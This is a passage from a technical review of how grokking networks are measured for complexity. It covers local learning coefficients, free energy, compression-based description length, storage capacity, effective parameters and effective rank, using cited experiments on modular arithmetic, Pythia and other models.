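For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorizing value lies between 2,782.5 and 27,136, and the late value is 80,896. Taken literally, the formulas imply that the memorizing solution is simpler, by a factor of about three even at its upper bound. The paper proposes the opposite ranking, which its estimates support.

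The late value would be lower if the network used fewer distinct neurons. The number in use, $K_{\text{eff}}$, would then replace K in the formula, with each neuron contributing 79. Since 27,136/79 ≈ 343.5, the late solution falls below the upper bound for memorizing only if it uses at most 343 of the 1,024 neurons, and below the lower bound only if it uses at most 35.

The upper bound applies here. The network receives each number as a row of 53 entries, with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, so every pair of numbers activates its own combination of weights, and random squared features can be independent on all the questions in the dataset. With 1,124 training questions, l is 1,124, which exceeds K, so the memorizing value is exactly 27,136.

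A network could in principle implement an addition rule with a small share of its neurons. But Cullen and colleagues interpret the growth of the final LLC with width as evidence that a wide network isn't just a small solution plus redundant neurons. That growth rules out a fixed number of neurons in use, $K_{\text{eff}}$, but $K_{\text{eff}}$ could still grow in proportion to the width K. In that case, the rule would be simpler than the memorizing solution only if it used less than p/(3p − 1) of the neurons, or about a third.

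The larger problem is that the two values belong to different models. Each is half the number of weight directions that matter when a given set of weights can vary:

| | Memorizing formula | Late formula |
|---|---|---|
| Weights allowed to vary | output layer only | both layers |
| Number of weights | 53 × 1,024 = 54,272 | 159 × 1,024 = 162,816 |
| Minus one rescaling per neuron | none | 1,024 |
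| Half the remainder | 27,136 | 80,896 |

Most of the difference comes from the 108,544 first-layer weights that the memorizing formula holds fixed. If a memorizing solution is also a minimum of the full network, unfreezing these weights would not lower its LLC, which would therefore be at least 27,136. The late formula cannot provide the missing comparison because it depends only on p and K and includes nothing specific to addition.

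The late formula also counts directions that don't change the network's outputs on the modular addition data. It counts 161,792 directions, but the whole table has 2,809 questions with 53 outputs each, or 148,877 outputs. Some directions must therefore leave every output unchanged, which violates the formula's condition that the loss change along all of them. The training set has only 1,124 × 53 = 59,572 outputs, so half the number of directions that change them can't exceed 29,786.

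Given this limit, the formulas don't establish whether the memorizing solution or the late solution is simpler. On the training loss, a memorizing solution of the full network would have an LLC between 27,136 and 29,786 if it is a minimum at which the counting rule holds. Under the same rule, the late solution's LLC could be at most 2,650 higher, but it could be much lower if the solution uses few neurons or relates them in special ways.

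Cullen and colleagues do not compare the two values numerically in the main text or the appendices. They describe the late formula as a generic reference value that trained networks may fall below, and they test only how it scales with p and K. Their evidence for a drop in LLC comes from the sampled curves.

Comparing different models can also reverse the ranking in practice. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, briefly describes an attempt at sine-wave regression, with a wide ReLU network as the memorizing solution and a linear model with sine and cosine features as the generalizing one. The memorizing network had the lower LLC, which Lakkapragada attributes to its many degenerate directions. A low LLC can thus result from an architecture with many redundant weights, so a fair test has to compare both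 solutions within the same network.

### Free energy and the time to grok

Even a correct ranking leaves open when the switch happens. Lakkapragada tested whether the free energies of the two solutions could also predict the delay. The idea comes from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, by which the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. The proposed formula is

$$r \propto \exp\left(\beta_{\text{eff}}\,(F_{\text{mem}} - F_{\text{gen}})\right),$$

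where r is the number of steps from memorizing to generalizing, F is each solution's free energy, and $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is an effective inverse temperature that depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40% of the addition table modulo 53 and estimated the LLC of the 168 that grokked, before and after they switched from memorizing to generalizing. The logarithm of the grokking delay decreased as the free-energy difference increased, but the fit explained little of the variation between runs. Leaving out the networks that didn't grok also excludes any that would have grokked with longer training, which could distort the slope of the fit.

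Lakkapragada considers the negative slope consistent with the hypothesis. But with a positive $\beta_{\text{eff}}$, the printed formula predicts a positive slope, meaning that a larger drop in free energy goes with a longer delay. The paper also gives $F_{\text{mem}} - F_{\text{gen}}$ as negative, although a drop in free energy makes it positive. A larger drop could plausibly speed up the switch, but then the formula needs the opposite sign. The result is at most weak evidence that the drop in free energy and the delay are related.

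A second test used 60 small networks that compress several features into a few dimensions and change suddenly several times during training. The fitted slope was positive with one method of detecting these changes and negative with a cruder one. Lakkapragada judged the test inconclusive.

Chemistry also gives a reason to expect the difference in free energy to be a poor predictor. A reaction's rate depends on the height of the barrier between its starting and final states, and two reactions with the same energy difference can have very different barriers. Crossing a barrier 10 units of temperature high takes about e⁵ ≈ 148 times as long as crossing one 5 units high. Lakkapragada did not measure the barrier and leaves a method for estimating it to future work.

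The LLC has the same limitation because it describes the loss surface only near one solution. Comparing the LLCs of two solutions therefore gives no information about the region between those solutions. With 1,124 examples and equal losses, an LLC gap of 100 favors the simpler solution by 100 × log 1,124 ≈ 702 nats. This overwhelming preference would be the same whether the loss sloped gently down to the simpler solution or a high barrier blocked the path.

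Changing the learning rate doesn't change the loss surface, so the LLC of every solution on it stays the same. Yet Cullen and colleagues found that larger learning rates sharply reduced the gap between training and validation accuracy, averaged over the run, and lowered the peak LLC during training. They suggest that large steps steer the network away from the most complex memorizing regions, so it spends less time in them. A simpler possible explanation is that larger steps cover the same distance sooner, and the lower peak doesn't rule this out.

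## The compressed size of modular arithmetic networks and language models

Compressing a trained network is another way to measure its complexity, and it needs no sampling around the solution. The smaller the file that still reproduces the network's behavior, the simpler the solution. *Grokking as Simplification* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark) attributed grokking to compression and tracked it with a count that generalizes the number of linear pieces in a ReLU network's function. During the compression phase, this count was linearly related to the test loss, while the parameter norm's relation to the loss was more complicated. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) measured complexity in bits by compressing the weights.

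### Removing noise before compression

A network's weights start out random, and training leaves much of that randomness in place. No program can compress random digits, so the compressed size of the raw weights mostly reflects noise. Suppose a network has 200,000 weights of 32 bits each, and its behavior depends on the first 5 bits of each weight before it switches from memorizing to generalizing and on the first 3 afterwards. The relevant information falls from 1 million bits to 600,000, but the compressed file stays near 6.4 million bits.

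When DeMoss and colleagues compressed the raw weights with bzip2, a standard compression program, the file size barely changed during training. It fell slightly when the regularized networks generalized, but the researchers caution that such changes may only reflect patterns that happen to suit bzip2.

No algorithm can decide in general whether a piece of information is random. DeMoss and colleagues therefore use the training loss as the criterion, and discard any detail whose removal hardly changes it. Their procedure has four steps:

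1. Approximate each weight matrix by a simpler one. A singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of patterns, each with its own strength, and the procedure keeps the strongest patterns until their strengths add up to a share τ of the total.
2. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of a step Δ.
3. Recompute the training loss, and reject the result if the loss has changed by ε or more.
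4. Compress an accepted result with bzip2 and record its size.

A search algorithm then proposes new values of τ and Δ. The smallest accepted file is the complexity estimate.

The first step saves space only if a few patterns are enough. The largest matrices in these transformers have 128 × 512 = 65,536 entries, and each pattern takes about 640 numbers, so ten patterns take about a tenth of the original space. If a matrix needs 103 or more patterns, they would take more space than the matrix itself, so the procedure keeps the matrix as it is. Overall, the procedure produced files 30 to 40 times smaller than naive compression did.

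The main results use a generous tolerance of ε = 1. A loss of 1 nat corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right answer, so a compressed network can be much less confident than the original. For comparison, random guessing among 113 answers has a loss of log 113 ≈ 4.7 nats. DeMoss and colleagues also tried other tolerances, which changed the file sizes but not their pattern over training.

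### Results on four modular operations

DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. The networks for addition and multiplication had one layer and trained on 20% of the possible questions, while those for subtraction and division had two layers and trained on 30%. Some networks had no regularization, some had weight decay alone, and others had a new regularizer that combines weight decay with random noise on the weights and a penalty on the effective rank of the weight matrices.

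On all four operations, the compressed size of networks trained with the new regularizer rose while they memorized and fell as they generalized, so the generalizing solution is simpler by this measure. Without regularization, the size rose and stayed high, and the networks never generalized.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The new regularizer could shrink the files by itself, because it favors low-rank matrices and weights that tolerate small errors, and the compression procedure exploits both properties. The unregularized networks also have not learned the rule, so the comparison mixes the effect of the regularizer with the effect of learning the rule. Regularized networks trained on random labels would separate them.

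The size of a compressed file is also only an upper bound on a network's Kolmogorov complexity, and comparing two upper bounds doesn't establish which true value is lower. The true values may be nearly equal, because a short program could recreate the weights exactly by rerunning the training from the same random seed. For a run that groks, the programs for the memorizing and generalizing networks would differ only in the number of training steps. The ranking by compressed size therefore depends on which regularities the compressor can find in the weights.

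DeMoss and colleagues go further and suggest that a transition in complexity is the central mechanism driving grokking. Work on effective rank, which is one ingredient of their procedure, counts against this. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, found that in transformers learning addition modulo 97, the rank fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, and that imposing a low rank did not make the networks generalize sooner. The drop in compressed size may likewise be a consequence of the switch to generalization rather than its cause.

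### When rounding alone misses the fall

DeMoss and colleagues also tried a simpler compressor that rounds the weights but skips the low-rank step, which produced files about twice as large. The compressed size still rose and then fell in networks trained with the new regularizer. In networks trained with weight decay alone, it did not follow this pattern for addition and subtraction, even though these networks generalized. Whether description length ranks the generalizing solution as simpler can therefore depend on the compressor, even for addition, the standard example of grokking.

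DeMoss and colleagues conclude that detecting the change requires relatively tight bounds. This is plausible because the addition rule uses a few waves, and a matrix built from a few waves has low rank even though its individual entries look irregular. Rounding treats each entry separately and would miss this structure. But a memorized table that stores one answer for both x + y and y + x also has structure that neither compressor exploits, so a better compressor might shrink the memorizing network by more than the generalizing one.

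A third compressor gives the same direction of change as the full procedure. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. They replaced each weight with a number from 0 to 3 according to its quartile within its layer and cut the matrices into 4 × 4 blocks. They gave each distinct block a score based on how often small, simple programs produce it, and added a small amount for repeats. The total stayed high during memorization, dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and was lowest at the end.

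Shrinking all the weights in a layer by the same factor leaves each weight in the same quartile, so weight decay can't lower this score just by making the weights smaller. But Zhang and colleagues don't use the loss to check whether the network still does the task with binned weights. Reordering the neurons can also change the score, because it rearranges the blocks without changing the network's function. A lower score is therefore better evidence that the weights became more orderly than that the network needs fewer bits.

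### Small weights and few bits

DeMoss and colleagues argue that a small parameter norm doesn't guarantee low complexity. In their simplified model, a positive weight with maximum size r and precision δ can hold log(r/δ) units of information. Weight decay reduces r, but the network can compensate by making δ smaller too.

A weight with a range of 8 and a precision of 1 can take 8 values, or 3 bits. Halving both the range and the precision divides the squared weight by four but still leaves 3 bits. The new regularizer therefore adds noise during training, which limits the precision directly because it obscures any detail finer than the noise. The rank penalty addresses another gap in weight decay, which acts on each weight separately and ignores information spread across many weights.

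This argument shows that norm and description length can differ, but not that they rank the memorizing and generalizing solutions in opposite orders. The two measures may partly disagree when networks are compressed by rounding alone. In the experiments of Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, a transformer's norm fell as it learned addition modulo 113, but rounding alone showed no clear fall in the number of bits needed to store similar networks trained with weight decay. When compression also includes the low-rank step, norm and file size move in the same direction as the network generalizes.

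### When description length matches the LLC

DeMoss and colleagues fitted the compressed size of the trained networks with curves of the form a log ε + b, where ε is the loss tolerance. The volume law behind the LLC implies the same form, because specifying a solution to within a loss tolerance ε takes about λ log(1/ε) nats. With an ideal compressor and a small tolerance, the slope would estimate the LLC, but a real compressor may give a different slope.

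Urdshals and colleagues prove a precise version of this link for the idealized two-part code introduced earlier. This code, which describes a distribution and then n examples, is longer than the best possible code by λ log n, to leading order. The proof assumes that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true distribution exactly.

The log n comes from choosing the precision to suit the amount of data. With a tolerance of ε, describing the distribution costs about λ log(1/ε) nats, and each example then costs up to about ε nats extra. The overhead is therefore roughly

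$$\lambda \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + n\,\varepsilon,$$

which is smallest at ε = λ/n, where it equals λ log(n/λ) + λ. For λ = 100 and n = 10,000, the costs in nats are as follows.

| Tolerance ε | Describing the distribution | Extra cost of the examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 | 1,000 | 1,230 |
| 0.01 | 461 | 100 | 561 |
| 0.001 | 691 | 10 | 701 |

With ten times as many examples, the best tolerance is ten times smaller, and the total rises by 100 × log 10 ≈ 230 nats. A finer grid would be wasted, since even the distribution that best fits n examples differs from the true one by an amount of order 1/n. DeMoss and colleagues keep ε fixed, so their file sizes don't include this growth with n.

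The theorem holds in the limit of large n. It assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution with finitely many outcomes, that the loss is an analytic function of the weights, and that every distribution in the model gives each outcome at least some fixed positive probability. Modular arithmetic violates the last condition because each question has one right answer and every other answer has probability zero. The theorem also concerns only the true distribution, so it does not cover the description length of a memorizing network, which answers most new questions incorrectly.

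Urdshals and colleagues also assign each competing solution a code length of nL + λ log n. This assignment reproduces the free-energy comparison, but it isn't part of the theorem.

Their argument for ordinary rounding is looser still. Rounding d weights to a grid of spacing h places a network in a small cell whose volume is proportional to $h^d$. Urdshals and colleagues require this volume to be no larger than that of the low-loss region, which is about $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, and this gives

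$$\text{bits per weight} \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

But a cell with a small enough volume may still not fit. For example, a unit square has the same area as a strip 100 units long and 0.01 wide, but it does not fit inside the strip.

### Compressing the Pythia language models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the relation on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. For each checkpoint, they clipped the weights to a range chosen to minimize the loss after rounding, then rounded them to an evenly spaced grid. They compared the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 with the estimated LLC.

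Over much of training, the number of bits needed rose linearly with the estimated LLC. The linear fits explained at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98), but Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of them. Both quantities also tend to rise during training, and two quantities that grow steadily over the same period will correlate strongly even if they measure different things. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting compressibility against the training step gives similar curves.

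Other ways of compressing or damaging the networks gave weaker relations.

| Method | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding, range chosen to minimize the loss | Linear over selected checkpoints, R² at least 0.98 |
| Rounding, range set by the largest weight | Needs more levels as the LLC rises, but linear fits are worse |
| Low-rank factorization | Mostly less compressible as the LLC rises, but levels off late in the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
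| Noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerated noise mostly falls as the LLC rises |
| Equal noise on all weights | More complicated, perhaps because the weights change in size |
| Removing attention heads at random | Loss curves too irregular for a comparison |

The formula also predicts far too few bits per weight. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula predicts λ/d bits per weight. The estimated LLCs are in the hundreds, so the prediction for a model with a billion parameters is less than a millionth of a bit per weight. Even a grid with only three values takes 1.6 bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their LLC estimates are unrealistically low for models of this size and treat them as useful only for comparing checkpoints of one model.

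The sampler may also explain part of the agreement. With the paper's settings, nβ = 30 and a tether of γ = 300, a direction needs a curvature of 10 to contribute half of its full value to the LLC estimate. The estimate therefore partly measures curvature, and rounding also raises the loss more where curvature is high. But curvature probably isn't the whole explanation, because adding equal noise to all weights tests curvature most directly, and the results of that test were less clearly related to the LLC.

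The Pythia results support using rounding and the LLC as related measures of complexity within a training run. Urdshals and colleagues did not separate memorizing from generalizing solutions in these models, so the results don't show which kind is more complex.

### Predicting a switch from code lengths

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether description length predicts when networks switch between solutions. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, they trained small networks to judge whether a handwritten digit is below 5. They added two more clues to the images, a color and a "watermark" of black and white pixels along one edge.

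In the first setup, the digit's shape determines the label exactly. Color is a simpler clue, but it agrees with the label in only 75% of images. In the second setup, the researchers flip 15% of the labels, so a network that relies on shape can be right at most 85% of the time. A network can determine the label exactly from color and watermark together, but only if it has learned which of two groups each of 100 random watermarks belongs to. This is close to a memorizing solution, because the learned groupings don't help with new watermarks.

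Marty and colleagues measured the complexity of each solution from its learning curve. They trained networks on growing datasets in which only one feature was informative, and used each network to predict the next batch of labels. The complexity is the total extra loss before the network reaches its final performance:

$$C \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\ell_i - \ell_N),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on the i-th label for the network trained on the examples before it, and $\ell_N$ is the loss on the same label for the final network. If the extra loss were 0.5 bits for the first 1,000 labels, 0.1 bits for the next 4,000 and zero after that, the complexity would be 500 + 400 = 900 bits. A feature that networks learn from few examples therefore counts as simple.

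The predicted switch comes where the difference in complexity equals the number of examples times the difference in loss per example. In the second setup, the solution that relies on shape has a loss of at least 0.61 bits per image because of the flipped labels, while the watermark solution's loss can in principle reach zero. If the watermark solution were 6,100 bits more complex, the switch would come at about 10,000 images. Marty and colleagues refined this calculation by including partly trained networks, which are simpler but less accurate.

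They then trained ordinary networks on datasets of different sizes and shuffled one feature at a time to find which one mattered most. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features were close to the predicted sizes, with a correlation of 0.976 across the configurations. As expected, networks adopted the shape sooner when the color was noisier, and switched to watermarks later when there were more watermark patterns. But the change was gradual, while the theory predicts that networks drop one feature completely as they adopt the next. Marty and colleagues suggest that networks near the switch use both features.

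This is good evidence that a difference in bits can predict a critical dataset size. Marty and colleagues estimated complexity using separate networks trained on one feature at a time, so they did not fit the estimates to the switches. But their measure is close to counting how many examples the same kind of network needs to learn each feature, and it doesn't involve compressing the weights. The result therefore doesn't show that file sizes like those of DeMoss and colleagues would predict the switch equally well. It also doesn't address when a switch happens during training, because Marty and colleagues trained every network until it stopped improving.

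### Storage capacity and learning time

Song and Ye tested a simpler hypothesis, that grokking begins at the network size where storage capacity first exceeds the number of bits in the training set's answers. A smaller network could not memorize all the answers.

Song and Ye measured capacity by training two-layer transformers on random labels and counting how many fewer bits it took to encode the labels with the networks' predictions than with blind guesses. The largest reduction grew by about 0.785 bits per parameter. For division modulo 113, a training set with half of all possible questions has 6,328 examples. Song and Ye count log₂ 115 ≈ 6.8 bits for each answer, because the vocabulary contains two symbols besides the 113 numbers, so the whole set takes about 43,300 bits. A network should therefore need about 55,000 parameters to memorize it.

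For several primes, the smallest networks that solved the task were slightly below this threshold, which suggests that they had learned a solution more compact than a table of answers. But many networks above the threshold generalized without delay, so capacity alone does not determine which solution a network learns first.

The size at which memorizing becomes as fast as generalizing was a better predictor of the size at which grokking began. Adding it to a model based on capacity alone significantly improved the fit, but how much it improved is uncertain because there were only ten primes and the predictors all grow with the prime.

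Capacity does help to predict how *fast* a network memorizes. What matters is the fraction f of its capacity that the training answers would fill. Across datasets and network sizes, memorization took about

$$12.1\,e^{11.1 f}$$

epochs, for f between 0.02 and 0.51. By this formula, filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 epochs and filling half takes about 3,100. Larger networks memorize a given dataset faster because it fills less of their capacity.

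Song and Ye combined a similar formula with one for the time to generalize, which also falls as networks grow. As the prime increases, there are more answers to memorize, and the range of network sizes in which memorizing is faster than generalizing narrows. The formulas predict that this range disappears at a prime of about 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. Above that value, no network size should grok with all ten random seeds. In the experiments, five combinations of network size and prime still did, at primes 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199.

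The prediction is less reliable when other training settings change. When Song and Ye varied the weight decay, they could identify both the crossing point and the start of grokking in only 19 of 42 cases. In those 19 cases, the crossing point added no detectable information beyond the prime and the weight decay.

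## Effective parameters and effective rank during grokking

Storage capacity measures how much a network could memorize, so it stays the same when the network groks. A measure that tracks the switch from memorizing to generalizing has to depend on what the network has learned. One approach counts the parameters a trained network effectively uses, and another counts the directions its weights or activations occupy.

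### Counting parameters from the weight on each label

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, count effective parameters without using the curvature of the loss. Their definition covers any method whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x)\,y_i.$$

Statisticians call such methods smoothers. If every label carries independent noise of variance σ², the prediction has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i s_i(x)^2$. A prediction that copies one label passes on all of its noise, while an average over many labels cancels most of it. In ordinary linear regression with p parameters, the squared weights add up to exactly p over the n training inputs. For any set of m inputs, Curth and colleagues therefore define the count as

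$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x_j)^2.$$

Nearest-neighbor prediction with 100 training examples is a simple example. With k = 1, each prediction copies the label of the closest example, so the squared weights add up to 1 and the effective parameter count is 100. With k = 5, each prediction averages five labels with weights of 0.2, so the squared weights add up to 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 and the count is 20.

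For the training inputs of a ridge regression, this count is the sum of the squares of the fractions h/(h + a), while the Hessian-based count is the sum of the fractions themselves, so the two are close when most fractions are near 0 or 1. The larger difference is that the Hessian-based count is a single number for each network, while this count can differ between training inputs and new ones because the weights $s_i(x)$ can differ.

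One rule returns the stored label for every training input and averages the five nearest labels for any other input. Its effective parameter count is 100 on the training inputs and 20 on new ones. A second rule always returns the single nearest label (k = 1), and its count is 100 on both. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and their counts differ only on new inputs.

The same thing happens in linear regression with more features than examples. The smallest-norm fit reproduces every training label, so its effective parameter count on the training inputs stays at n however many features it has. Curth and colleagues found in their experiments that its count on new inputs fell as they added features beyond n. They use this to explain double descent, in which test error rises as a model grows and then falls again once the model can fit its data perfectly. When they plotted test error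 against the count on new inputs, it followed an ordinary U-shaped curve.

### Adding up the training steps of a network

A neural network's output is not obviously a weighted sum of training labels. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, write it as one by following the network through training. With squared loss, one small gradient step of size γ changes the output for input x by approximately

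$$\Delta f(x) \approx \gamma \sum_i K(x, x_i)\,\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr).$$

Here $K(x, x_i)$ measures how similarly the outputs for $x$ and $x_i$ respond to changes in the weights. It is the inner product of their gradients, divided by the batch size. Each step adds a weighted sum of labels and earlier predictions. The earlier predictions are weighted sums of labels, plus a term from the initial network, so the final output has the same form.

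Suppose a network starts with an output of zero and trains on a single example with label y. Let the kernel K be 1 between the training input and itself and 0.5 between the training input and a new input, and let the learning rate γ be 0.5. After one step, the outputs on the training input and the new input are 0.5y and 0.25y. After two steps they are 0.75y and 0.375y, and they approach y and 0.5y. Squaring the final coefficients of y gives an effective parameter count of 1 on the training input and 0.25 on the new one.

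The approximation treats the network as linear only within each step, so K can change as the network learns. On a small MNIST task with low learning rates, Jeffares and colleagues found that its error was negligible and orders of magnitude smaller than the error from linearizing the network once at its initial weights. The squared weights measure how heavily and unevenly a prediction relies on individual labels, but in a network they no longer exactly equal the noise variance, because the labels also affect training and so change K.

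### The gap between training and new inputs

Jeffares and colleagues tracked both counts while replicating two grokking experiments. Earlier studies had reported that the parameter norm grew late in training in the first experiment, and that weight decay shrank it in the second. In the first, a network with 500 hidden units learned a quadratic function of 100 inputs from 550 examples. In the second, a network with initial weights six times their usual size learned to tell handwritten 3s from 5s.

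In both experiments, the count on test inputs and the count on training inputs diverged as test error improved. Making the activation function less suited to the quadratic task, or enlarging the initial weights of the digit classifier, delayed both generalization and the divergence. In the hardest version of the quadratic task, test error first rose. During that period, the count on test inputs rose above the count on training inputs, then dropped below it.

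When the digit classifier started from ordinary weights, it generalized in about 100 steps instead of 100,000, and its counts were much lower on both kinds of input. This fits the idea that a network with a better starting point has less to learn from the labels.

These results favor the count over the raw norm as a description of grokking, because the counts diverged whether the norm rose or fell. But a wide gap between the counts doesn't guarantee generalization. If K is zero between the new input and the training input in the example above, training never changes the output for the new input. The count for the new input is then zero and the gap is as wide as possible, although the network has learned nothing about that input. A lookup table that gives the same default answer to every unknown question would also have a count of zero on new inputs. The count is informative only for networks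 whose predictions on new inputs depend on the training labels.

One network therefore has two complexities, and anyone who describes a tradeoff between fit and complexity must specify which one they mean. The two nearest-neighbor rules that fit all 100 examples both have 100 effective parameters on the training inputs, so a tradeoff based on that count favors neither. On new inputs, the averaging rule has 80 fewer effective parameters. But gradient descent doesn't use the new inputs, so something else would have to lead it to a solution with a low count there. Jeffares and colleagues present the gap as a measure of benign overfitting, meaning a perfect fit to the training data that does no harm elsewhere, and not as a cause of the switch.

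### Two versions of effective rank

Effective rank measures how many directions a weight matrix uses. Each singular value of the matrix gives the strength of one direction. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are normalized to sum to 1. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4.

Some researchers square the singular values before computing the effective rank, which gives more weight to the strongest directions. For the singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 2.2 without squaring and 1.2 with it. Truong (2026) squares them in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, but Mehendale and Chopra don't, so their effective ranks are not directly comparable.

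Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant leaves its effective rank unchanged, but rescaling individual neurons can change it.

### Rank at the switch and rank at the end

Truong measured the effective rank of the embedding in small MLPs that learned addition modulo 59. The networks trained for 200,000 steps with their parameter norm held at a fixed multiple of the value at which an unconstrained network generalizes.

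| Network | Rank when test accuracy reached 90% | Rank at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fast to generalize | about 50 | about 7 |
| Slowest to generalize | about 10 | about 4 |
| Norm multiple 1.05 | 48 | 12 |
| Norm multiple 1.00 | 46 | 42 |

Complexity measured at the switch can misrank solutions, as the last two networks show. At that moment, the network at 1.05 looks slightly more complex than the one at 1.00, but by the end its rank is less than a third of the other's. The network at 1.00 never quite reached full test accuracy, and Truong treats it as a boundary case.

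The rank typically took 18,000 steps after the switch to settle, about as long as the network had needed to generalize. Without a fixed norm, the rank at the switch was still about twice its final value for addition and multiplication. For parity, it was 23 at the switch and 3 at the end.

The rank measured at the end of a run may not be its final value. In some networks with weak weight decay, the rank levelled off at about 22 after generalization, then fell to about 4 while the norm roughly doubled. Truong therefore checks that the rank has stopped changing before using it as a reference, but it could still drop again in a longer run.

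Norm and rank also put the fully generalizing MLPs in opposite orders, since a higher fixed norm always went with a lower final rank. One-layer transformers showed no such pattern, so a high norm doesn't generally imply a low rank.

### How much of the compression follows generalization

Truong compared only networks that generalized. Mehendale and Chopra also included memorizing networks and found that the ranking can depend on when the rank is measured. In their MLPs, effective rank was about 116 out of 128 when the networks generalized and fell to 104 by step 100,000. Networks of the same design trained on random labels, which can only memorize, ended at 113.7. The generalizing networks therefore had a slightly higher rank than the random-label networks at the switch to generalization, and a clearly lower rank only much later. The random-label networks had fitted just 84% of their training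 data, so the small difference at the switch is weak evidence.

The two solutions differed much more in the transformers. All 29 networks that grokked had memorized their training data within 250 steps, but they reached 95% test accuracy only between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The step at which rank fell most sharply had a correlation of 0.99 with the step at which test accuracy reached 95%. After step 4,000, the effective rank of one large matrix fell by about 60% in the networks that grokked and by 15–23% in seven that never did.

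Mehendale and Chopra compared networks at step 15,000 by counting the directions that held 99% of the matrix's squared singular values. Networks that had already generalized used about 22 directions, those that would generalize later used 67, and one that never did used 81. Because all the networks had trained for the same number of steps, time spent under weight decay doesn't explain the difference.

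In these transformers, compression came only partly after generalization. The drop in rank began about 1,900 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, though nearly always after accuracy had passed 10%. About 63% of the drop came after the 95% mark. That share excludes an earlier fall in rank, in which weight decay removed the random initial weights. If the earlier fall is included, only about a third of the total drop came after generalization.

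This difference in accounting helps reconcile the two studies. Truong measures compression from initialization and finds that a transformer without layer normalization had completed 87% of its embedding's compression by the switch. The corresponding figure for the embedding in Mehendale and Chopra's similar transformer is 78%. Adding layer normalization in Truong's experiment lowered the share from 87% to 25%, but with few seeds. With a simpler normalization applied only to the embedding, the share was 90%. This is evidence against the explanation that the delay occurs because the network ignores the scale of its inputs.

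### Forcing the rank down

The finding that imposing a low rank doesn't speed up generalization depends on a careful choice of control. Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank by writing a weight matrix as a product of two smaller ones. This factorization changes training even when it doesn't limit the rank, so they compared each low-rank network with a factorized network of full rank.

The final transformer solution needs only about 13 directions of the matrix that feeds its MLP layer. Limiting the matrix to 32 directions barely changed the average time to generalize, which was 14,350 steps compared with 14,100 without the limit. Four of five networks generalized with a limit of 24 and three of five with a limit of 16, and those that did took longer on average. Limiting the embedding was more harmful and prevented 15 of 20 networks from generalizing.

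In the MLP, a rank limit of 64 slowed generalization. The factorized network generalized after 2,450 steps with the limit and 1,667 without it. The ordinary network took 12,483 steps, so using it as the control would wrongly suggest that the limit made generalization about five times faster.

Each of these comparisons used three to five networks per setting, and the transformers' times varied by thousands of steps, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. A hard limit on rank also differs from gradual pressure toward low rank, although a penalty that gradually compressed the MLP's first layer delayed generalization too. The results also don't show whether training favors the generalizing solution for some other reason, such as its norm, and lowers the rank as a side effect.

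A measure can also indicate compression that hasn't happened. In the MLP, the number of directions needed to preserve test accuracy fell from 110 to 65 after generalization, but the number needed to keep the outputs within 10% of their original values stayed at about 122. The gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers had widened, so the network could lose more directions before its answers changed.

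### Spectral entropy against the norm

The entropy used to define effective rank can also be computed for a network's activations. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected the activations just before the output layer for 512 training inputs. They computed the entropy of the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, taking each eigenvalue as a share of their sum, and divided it by its maximum. This gives 1 if the activations spread equally in all directions and 0 if they lie along a single line.

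In ten transformers learning addition modulo 97, this entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 by the time test accuracy reached 99%. With 128 dimensions, that is a drop from about 44 effective directions to 19. The norm grew early and then levelled off. Some checkpoints had nearly the same norm but very different entropies and test accuracies, so one could not have told from the norm alone which solution governed the outputs.

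Truong and colleagues then compared how well seven quantities predicted the number of steps remaining before generalization. They fitted the same kind of power law to each, using 1,436 measurements. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the fit did worse than always guessing the average.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Entropy minus its critical value | 0.507 |
| Entropy | 0.379 |
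| Parameter norm | 0.074 |
| Inverse of the parameter norm | 0.074 |
| Training error | −0.074 |
| Rate of change of entropy | −0.119 |
| Rate of change of the norm | −0.164 |

The first predictor has an advantage, since its critical value is the average entropy at which these networks generalized. Plain entropy is a fairer comparison with the norm, and it still predicts much better. But any quantity that changes steadily during training will help to predict the time remaining, and a norm that has levelled off can't. The seven predictors don't include an obvious baseline, the number of steps already taken. The table shows that entropy predicts the time remaining better than the norm does in this experiment, but it doesn't show that entropy drives the switch.

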